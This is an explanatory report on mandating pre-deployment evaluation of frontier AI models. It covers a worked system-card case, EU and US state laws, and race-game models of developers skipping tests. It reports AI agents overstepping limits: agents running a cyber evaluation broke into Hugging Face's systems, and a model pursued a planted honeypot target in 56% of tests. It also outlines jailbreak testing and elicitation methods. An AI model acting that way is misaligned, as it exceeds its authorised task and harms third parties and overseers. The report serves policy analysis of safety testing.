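# Can pre-deployment evaluation of AI models be mandated when companies compete and do not comply?

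## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and what does it mean to mandate one?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test, or usually a set of tests, of an AI model before its developer releases it to users. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. The practice centres on the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and on the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. These companies train a model on very large amounts of data rather than programming each ability, then find out by experiment what it can do, so a new model may have abilities that nobody planned.

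Frontier developers began this testing voluntarily. A developer typically publishes a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, and reports the results for each new model in a system card. A mandate makes some part of this practice a legal duty, backed by a sanction. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) justifies its mandate in its opening findings, which state that the major developers already had frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It is less clear whether a legal duty can fix this, because a developer that tests carefully may lose ground to one that releases first.

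### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents one evaluation from the choice of a risk to the decision to release. Astra was the most capable model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broadly released. The company's safety framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones.

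A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack, for example, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, with no human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. These conditions are based on particular scenarios, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

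The evaluators started with ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch, and earns credit for up to 16 steps towards running code of its own choosing. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI distrusted this score because in one task the model had failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from training. The company then built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two flaws nobody had reported.

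A score on a fixed set of tasks shows what a model did under one set of conditions. Evaluators want to know the most it could do, so they try better prompts, more tools, more time, further training, or a version of the model that does not refuse. This is called elicitation. For Astra, OpenAI's security experts chose a hardened browser and a hardened operating system as targets. They gave the model source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety and could not offer ideas. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, but on a build that lacked some of the public version's defences. It then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, as instructed. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours. If the evaluators had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure on the browser. OpenAI still describes all its results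 as a lower bound.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though OpenAI's own experts had seen it break two hardened targets. The threshold is defined in terms of "many" such systems, with no number given, so deciding whether Astra had crossed it required judgment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

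OpenAI released Astra despite that conclusion. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, trained the model to refuse more, and added monitors that can halt a task. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient. Release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. In a safety framework like this one, a threshold determines which precautions a model needs, but the developer decides whether it has taken them.

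### What evaluators test, and who they are

The browser attack tested capability, meaning the most the model can do. A test of behaviour measures what the model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI built a behaviour test after agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators set very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed a tempting target, a "honeypot", in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the honeypot in 56% of tests, while Astra pursued it in none.

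Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections withstand attempts to bypass them. On a set of "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Both SecureBio figures matter because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

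These tests need different set-ups. SecureBio switched the production filters off to measure Astra's knowledge of biology and used a protected version to measure refusals. A law that only requires developers to "test the model" doesn't specify which version they must test, and a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. OpenAI released Astra with the most dangerous cyber rating on its scale and what the company described as its strongest safeguards. Thresholds also differ between developers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has two of its own for chemical and biological weapons, and in July 2026 it treated its Claude Opus 5 model as having reached the lower one, which concerns weapons that already exist.

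Developers do most of this work themselves. Outside organisations such as Irregular and SecureBio also test models by arrangement with the developer, and governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute designs and runs tests to give governments an independent picture of what frontier models can do. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the two bodies, then both called AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested o1 before its release in December 2024.

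How much an outside evaluator can learn about a model depends on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, the lowest level, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers but has hardly any information about the model. "Grey-box" access provides substantial information. At the highest level, the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings and has comprehensive documentation. The paper treats the length of access separately, since full access for two days may be less useful than partial access for a month.

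### Four duties that go by one name

People who call for mandatory testing may have any of four legal duties in mind.

A mandate can require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, as SB 53 does for large frontier developers. The developer decides most of what its framework requires, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that SB 53 makes the commitments in it legally binding, with a fine for breaking them.

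A mandate may require a developer to test its models. SB 53 does this only indirectly. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and must publish a report with each new model that summarises the assessments made under that framework, but the statute doesn't list any tests. The European Union's Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. It goes further than SB 53 by setting standards for the evaluations themselves, including the access, staff and computing power that evaluators should have.

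The Code also requires developers who sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test a new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. In California, a developer must describe how it uses third parties and disclose how far they took part, but the statute as written does not appear to require it to use any.

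Last, a developer may face a release gate, a rule that bars it from releasing the model until a named condition is met, such as a regulator's consent. A legislature can soften the gate with a review deadline, after which the developer may release the model even if the evaluator has not finished. SB 53 has no release gate. Its report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can publish the results and release the model at the same time. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that under the Californian approach, companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been properly tested before they allow it to be deployed, which is a step towards a gate.

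The burden grows from one duty to the next. Publishing a framework barely delays a release, an outside evaluation can take weeks, and an approval rule gives someone else control over the release date. With Astra, OpenAI had published a framework, run tests and allowed outside evaluation, and its own leadership then made the final decision. A law imposing the first three duties would mostly have required work OpenAI was already doing, while an approval rule would have given the final decision to someone else.

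### Deployment and internal use

What counts as a pre-deployment evaluation depends on the definition of "deployment." SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count. This exception is sensible, because without it a developer that sent its model to Irregular for testing would already have deployed it.

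The definition also leaves out use by the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively inside the organisation that developed it. Employees often use such a model for valuable tasks. They may use a version that refuses no requests, and may let it change the company's code or launch training runs. Outsiders see none of this unless the company tells them. An internal model can also change continuously, with no release date to prompt an evaluation, so it is unclear what "pre-deployment" would mean in a rule about it.

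The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this matters in practice, because the agents did their damage during a test. OpenAI responded with controls on its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes safeguards "across all stages of the training process", and Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which are tests of behaviour, before staff could use it widely.

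California's SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models, but it is less clear whether the EU's AI Act does. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must address internal use and provide for a review before the developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, though Kwon and Casper note that the statute does not define "extensively". Large developers must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that the AI Act mentions "placing on the market" for general-purpose models but not "putting into service", so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover purely internal use. Apollo finds this argument unpersuasive because developers build these models into working systems, and the Act does apply "putting into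 service" to systems.

### Forms of noncompliance

The plainest failure is to release a model without an evaluation that the law, or the developer's own binding framework, requires. A similar failure is to evaluate the model but get the results only after users have it. How much harm the delay does depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model, which is possible if it runs on the developer's own servers but not once people have downloaded it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the considerations that affect when to test.

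Thin testing is harder to see from outside. The developer runs an evaluation on time, but with too few hours, weak elicitation or too little access for the evaluator to find what the model can do. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives "avoid underestimating model capabilities" as a purpose of elicitation, but a developer in a hurry can do less of it. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get little access, information or time. Even in the Astra case, the UK institute, which was examining how easily monitors could follow the model's reasoning, noted that limited time had made its analysis less thorough and that it could not complete its tests of the model as an agent. Nobody has shown that this broke a rule, and thin testing often doesn't, because few rules specify how much testing is enough.

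A developer can also test properly but not report the results, or report them misleadingly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they removed.

A developer can also meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The Astra evaluation included a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, with a threshold for concern of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a right answer, because the model might know what it declined to say, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as dangerous in this field. A developer that published only the first would have run the required test, reported a true result and stayed under the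 threshold. A lawyer might call that compliance, but this report counts it as noncompliance because it hides whether the model is dangerous, which is what a mandate exists to find out.

Any of these can be an enforcement failure or a design problem. A realistic increase in detection or sanctions would correct an enforcement failure. A design problem results from how the rule is built and would persist under any realistic enforcement.

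## What does the law require before release today?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois will require much the same from 1 January 2027. The US federal government tests models only by agreement with their developers.

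The table compares the four laws that place duties on developers. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. These laws use the number of operations as a rough measure of how capable the model might be.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
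| **Who it covers** | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California | Closely follows California |
| **Which duties** | Testing; a framework and outside evaluation through the Code of Practice | Framework; testing as the framework provides | Framework; testing as the framework provides | Framework; testing as the framework provides; yearly outside audit |
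| **Can anyone stop a release?** | Not in advance; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | No | No approval of models, but the developer must have a disclosure statement on file | No approval of models |
| **Internal use** | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Who enforces** | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings | Attorney General |
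| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### The European Union

Only the AI Act requires evaluation directly. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks. Kodama and Chen explain that these duties apply above the 10^25 threshold unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The EU can also designate smaller models individually, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,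 a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules.

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what counts as passing. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail, including provisions on outside evaluators and their access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, but it must still comply with Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it does. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that have not signed compare their own measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. CSIS points out that the Act itself does not mandate third-party evaluation. A company outside the Code could therefore try to persuade the Commission that testing by its own staff is enough.

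Signatories must also test for more kinds of risk than the American states name. The Code and SB 53 both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and loss of control over a model. The Code also covers harmful manipulation of people.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer for breaching the evaluation duty, refusing to give access or failing to carry out a measure it has requested. But developers do not have to wait for the Commission before releasing a model, so these powers will mostly apply to models already in use.

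### California: the developer writes the standard

SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject.

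Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run a biological weapons test, with a stated threshold, before every release. If it releases a model without that test, it has broken the law. A competitor might promise only that qualified staff will review biological risks and decide what testing is appropriate. If the competitor skips the same test, it has probably not broken the law. The Attorney General could argue that the competitor's framework is too vague to meet the statute's requirements, but the statute sets no minimum number of tests.

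A developer can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and it must review the framework at least once a year. The statute does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A developer that finds one of its own tests too slow can therefore drop the test, publicly explain why, and then release the model lawfully.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues offer a reason for giving companies this much freedom. They argue that legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. In their account, SB 53 addresses this by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose evidence that later laws can draw on. If that is the aim, even a weak framework has some value, because it shows legislators what a company was willing to promise. It does much less to ensure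 that anyone has tested a particular model well.

The Attorney General also needs a way to find out that a developer has skipped a test, and SB 53 relies partly on the company's staff for this. It protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General or to federal authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a skipped evaluation is not an incident under the statute's definition, which mostly concerns actual harm.

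Because of the revenue threshold, a company that trains a frontier model but earns $500 million a year or less does not need a framework. It must publish a short report with each model, covering matters such as supported languages and intended uses, but the report need not mention any risk assessment. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release a very capable model in California without evaluating it for severe risks and still comply with this law. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

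### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more acts, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires a developer to have a model tested.

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The act states that it does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying an AI model.

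SB 813 sets no penalty for going without an audit, but it gives developers some reason to pay for one. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that an audit took place under one of the act's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or carry out a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. Companies could already seek independent testing before the two acts, as the trade publication CIO Dive noted when Newsom signed them. The acts should make it easier to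 tell which auditors are qualified.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed a great deal since Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, and many descriptions of it are out of date. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), a law firm's summary from January, describes the original text, which prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed a replacement she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

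The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53. The new article drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. Of the provisions these three states have enacted, the ban came closest to a release gate, although the developer would have been the first to judge the risk.

The amended act is still somewhat stricter than California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Both states require the same quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, but in New York a developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on the large developers. It can issue rules and may consider adding reporting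 or publication requirements, so New York can ask for more information without another law.

The act also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, so this requirement does not make release depend on whether a model is safe. The developer normally renews the statement every two years rather than for each model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty under the act.

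Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same exception as California's law for models shared for development or evaluation, but adds "researching", so a developer in Illinois may be able to share a model somewhat more widely before its report is due.

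In Illinois, large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

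The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028. No other American law requires this of frontier developers. California and New York considered outside checks but dropped them. An amended version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee intended the delay to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

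Latham & Watkins calls the Illinois requirement a compliance audit. Such an audit checks whether a company has met its obligations, which is different from having an outside evaluator test each new model. Because the audit is annual, it may take place months after a release. It could still reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, and a company that expects an auditor to ask for records has more reason to run the test.

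### Federal testing is voluntary

US federal law does not require developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. People sometimes say it does, which is understandable because the government came close to such a rule in the spring of 2026 and does test many models.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June instead set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their models before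 release.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the new agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its reviews include attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and CAISI has said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies then patched.

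Some of this testing has been useful, but the arrangement does not legally require developers to take part or to wait for CAISI to finish before releasing a model. Carvao supports the evaluations but wants Congress to put them in a statute that defines which models and risks they cover and sets time limits for the review. He argues that otherwise the policy depends too heavily on executive orders and may not survive a change of administration.

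The federal government can use export controls to restrict who uses a particular model. On 12 June 2026 it issued a directive that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who are not US citizens. The directive did not create a general duty to evaluate models before release.

The most recent federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. This is similar to the Illinois audit, except that the accord carries no sanction. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

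### The dispute over federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. The Trump administration wants to use preemption to replace state AI laws with a lighter national framework. The only binding American duties on frontier developers come from the states, so their survival depends on whether the administration succeeds.

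Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress to override these laws or the courts to strike them down.

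The administration argues that a patchwork of state rules raises costs and slows American companies in their competition with China. This argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state laws are so similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed their shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A developer could meet most of the requirements in all three states by following the strictest version of each. The Illinois audit would probably be the largest extra cost.

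Supporters of the state laws answer that there is no federal law to replace them. When Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). CSIS accepts the case for a single national framework, but thinks Congress should build it from what the states have learned.

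SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. California's Office of Emergency Services can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's rule, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that month that the federal government was still working out how to govern advanced AI. Varona (2026) reported that on 18 November California published recommendations for further safety legislation to close what it called a federal oversight "gap". If Congress overrides the state laws without requiring evaluation itself, American developers will have no binding obligation at home to evaluate their models before release, though Article 55 would still apply to the models they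 offer in Europe.

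## Why would a developer skip or shorten an evaluation?

Testing takes time and money, and a developer that tests may release its model after a rival has won the customers. So a developer's incentive to test depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help analyze this decision.

### A race between two developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast. The faster developer takes the whole prize, and two equally fast ones split it. But a developer that always skips precautions risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

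The table treats the precautions as pre-deployment evaluation and applies the paper's formula at two levels of risk. The numbers are average gains per step, in arbitrary units, after allowing for the chance of disaster.

| | 60% risk of disaster | 90% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Both test** | 51 each | 51 each |
| **Both skip** | 31 each | 8 each |
| **Only one tests** | 1 for the tester, 61 for the other | 1 for the tester, 15 for the other |

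In the 60% column, if the rival tests, a developer gets 51 by testing and 61 by skipping. If the rival skips, it gets 1 by testing and 31 by skipping. Skipping gives the higher score in both cases, so both developers skip and get 31 each, although each would get 51 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking it.

At 90% risk, a developer whose rival tests gets 51 by testing and 15 by skipping. If the rival skips, the developer gets 1 by testing and 8 by skipping. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to test as long as it trusts the other to do so. Two developers that trust each other will test without any law, but without that trust both will skip and be worse off than if both had tested.

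It is hard to tell from developers' statements whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These answers fit either game, because in both a developer would rather have everyone pause than nobody. The games differ in whether a developer would still pause once its rivals had stopped.

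*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about people, though not companies. In its experiment, 338 participants played a similar race in pairs. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis done after the original hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. They still suggest that a developer may react more to a rival's release than to its own estimate of the danger.

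### How an enforced mandate changes the choice

Suppose a regulator fines any developer that skips the tests. The developer cares about the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. With an expected penalty of 40 in the 60% column, a developer whose rival tests earns 51 by testing and 21 by skipping. If the rival skips, the developer earns 1 by testing and loses 9 by skipping. Each developer now does better by testing, whatever the other does.

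With a weaker expected penalty of 20, a developer's best choice depends on what its rival does. Testing earns more if the rival tests (51 versus 41), but skipping earns more if the rival skips (11 versus 1). The mandate has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which developers will comply if they expect their rivals to comply. The same law with the same fines could therefore work well in one industry and fail in another. At 90% risk, an expected penalty of 10 is enough to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

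If only one developer complies, it gets 1 and its rival gets 61. The winning model is untested and carries the same 60% risk as it would without a mandate, so the compliant developer has only given up its share of the prize.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies whose race could cause a catastrophe for all of them, and reaches a less extreme conclusion. If one company slows to the pace that is best for the industry as a whole, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the companies race and 6% under a common rule. These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

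Gan also considers a rule that requires every company to do more safety work but doesn't limit its speed. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of each company's computing power lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%, but the companies respond by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit. An evaluation mandate could have the same weakness if developers cut other precautions to make up for the time spent on testing.

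### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what makes such a race more dangerous. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

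Suppose capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety does, and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. With five teams, the risk is 60% if nobody knows any team's capability and about 67% in the other two cases.

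More competitors usually increase the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Information about rivals' capability also adds to the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety.

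That result is weaker evidence against making developers publish their evaluations than it seems, because the teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that works in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, adds that faster detection can hurt, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

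What developers learn about each other therefore matters for a mandate. A developer can more safely run its tests when it has proof that a rival has done the same, but learning that the rival's model scored almost as well as its own may make testing riskier. The reports that California's SB 53 requires can reveal both.

### When regulation helps and when it backfires

The race model at the start of this section builds on *To regulate or not*, in which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examined when a rule against unsafe development would leave developers better off on average. If the prize is close and skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast, the answer depends on whether the risk of disaster lies above or below two thresholds, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). At the speed used here, *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

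When the risk is below 33%, developers gain more on average if everyone skips precautions. At 20% risk, for example, two developers that skip testing get about 62 each, compared with 51 if both test. The losses from enforcing safety then exceed the benefits. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe by copying more successful ones, so a rule adds little. Regulation helps between 33% and 78%, where everyone would gain if all developers were safe, but competition leads them to skip precautions.

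Near the top of that middle range, a developer's decision depends on whether it trusts its rival to test. At 70% risk, a developer whose rival tests gets 51 by testing and 46 by skipping, so it prefers to test. But if it thinks the rival is as likely to skip as to test, it expects about 26 from testing and 34 from skipping. A credible mandate could change its decision just by making it more confident that the rival will test.

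When the prize is far off and developers depend on the gains they make along the way, Han and colleagues find that safe strategies do well without much help, and that under some conditions more risk-taking would raise average gains.

A regulator rarely knows the risk well enough to say which case applies. Han and colleagues therefore propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and punishing only those that break it. In their model, this avoids the harm that blanket sanctions do at low risk and still improves safety in the middle range. SB 53 similarly punishes large developers for breaking commitments they wrote themselves. But unlike developers in the model, those covered by SB 53 cannot refuse to make commitments or make them conditional on what rivals promise.

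These papers are a weak basis for arguing against a mandate on biological or cyber risks. They measure welfare by developers' average gains, but most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not developers. If the model included those deaths, skipping precautions would be best for everyone only at much lower levels of risk. There is also little evidence on how much regulation changes real outcomes, and few researchers have tried to quantify this, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

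A rule that is too weak can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer that builds a model and a specialist company that adapts it, sharing the revenue and the work. A minimum safety standard for the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard, presumably because the general developer then leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. A mandate that covers the company that trains the model is less prone to this problem.

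### Do developers behave like this in practice?

In the best-known allegation, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time sharply. GPT-4 had six months of testing and o3 only days, according to the newspaper's figures as relayed in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and one tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

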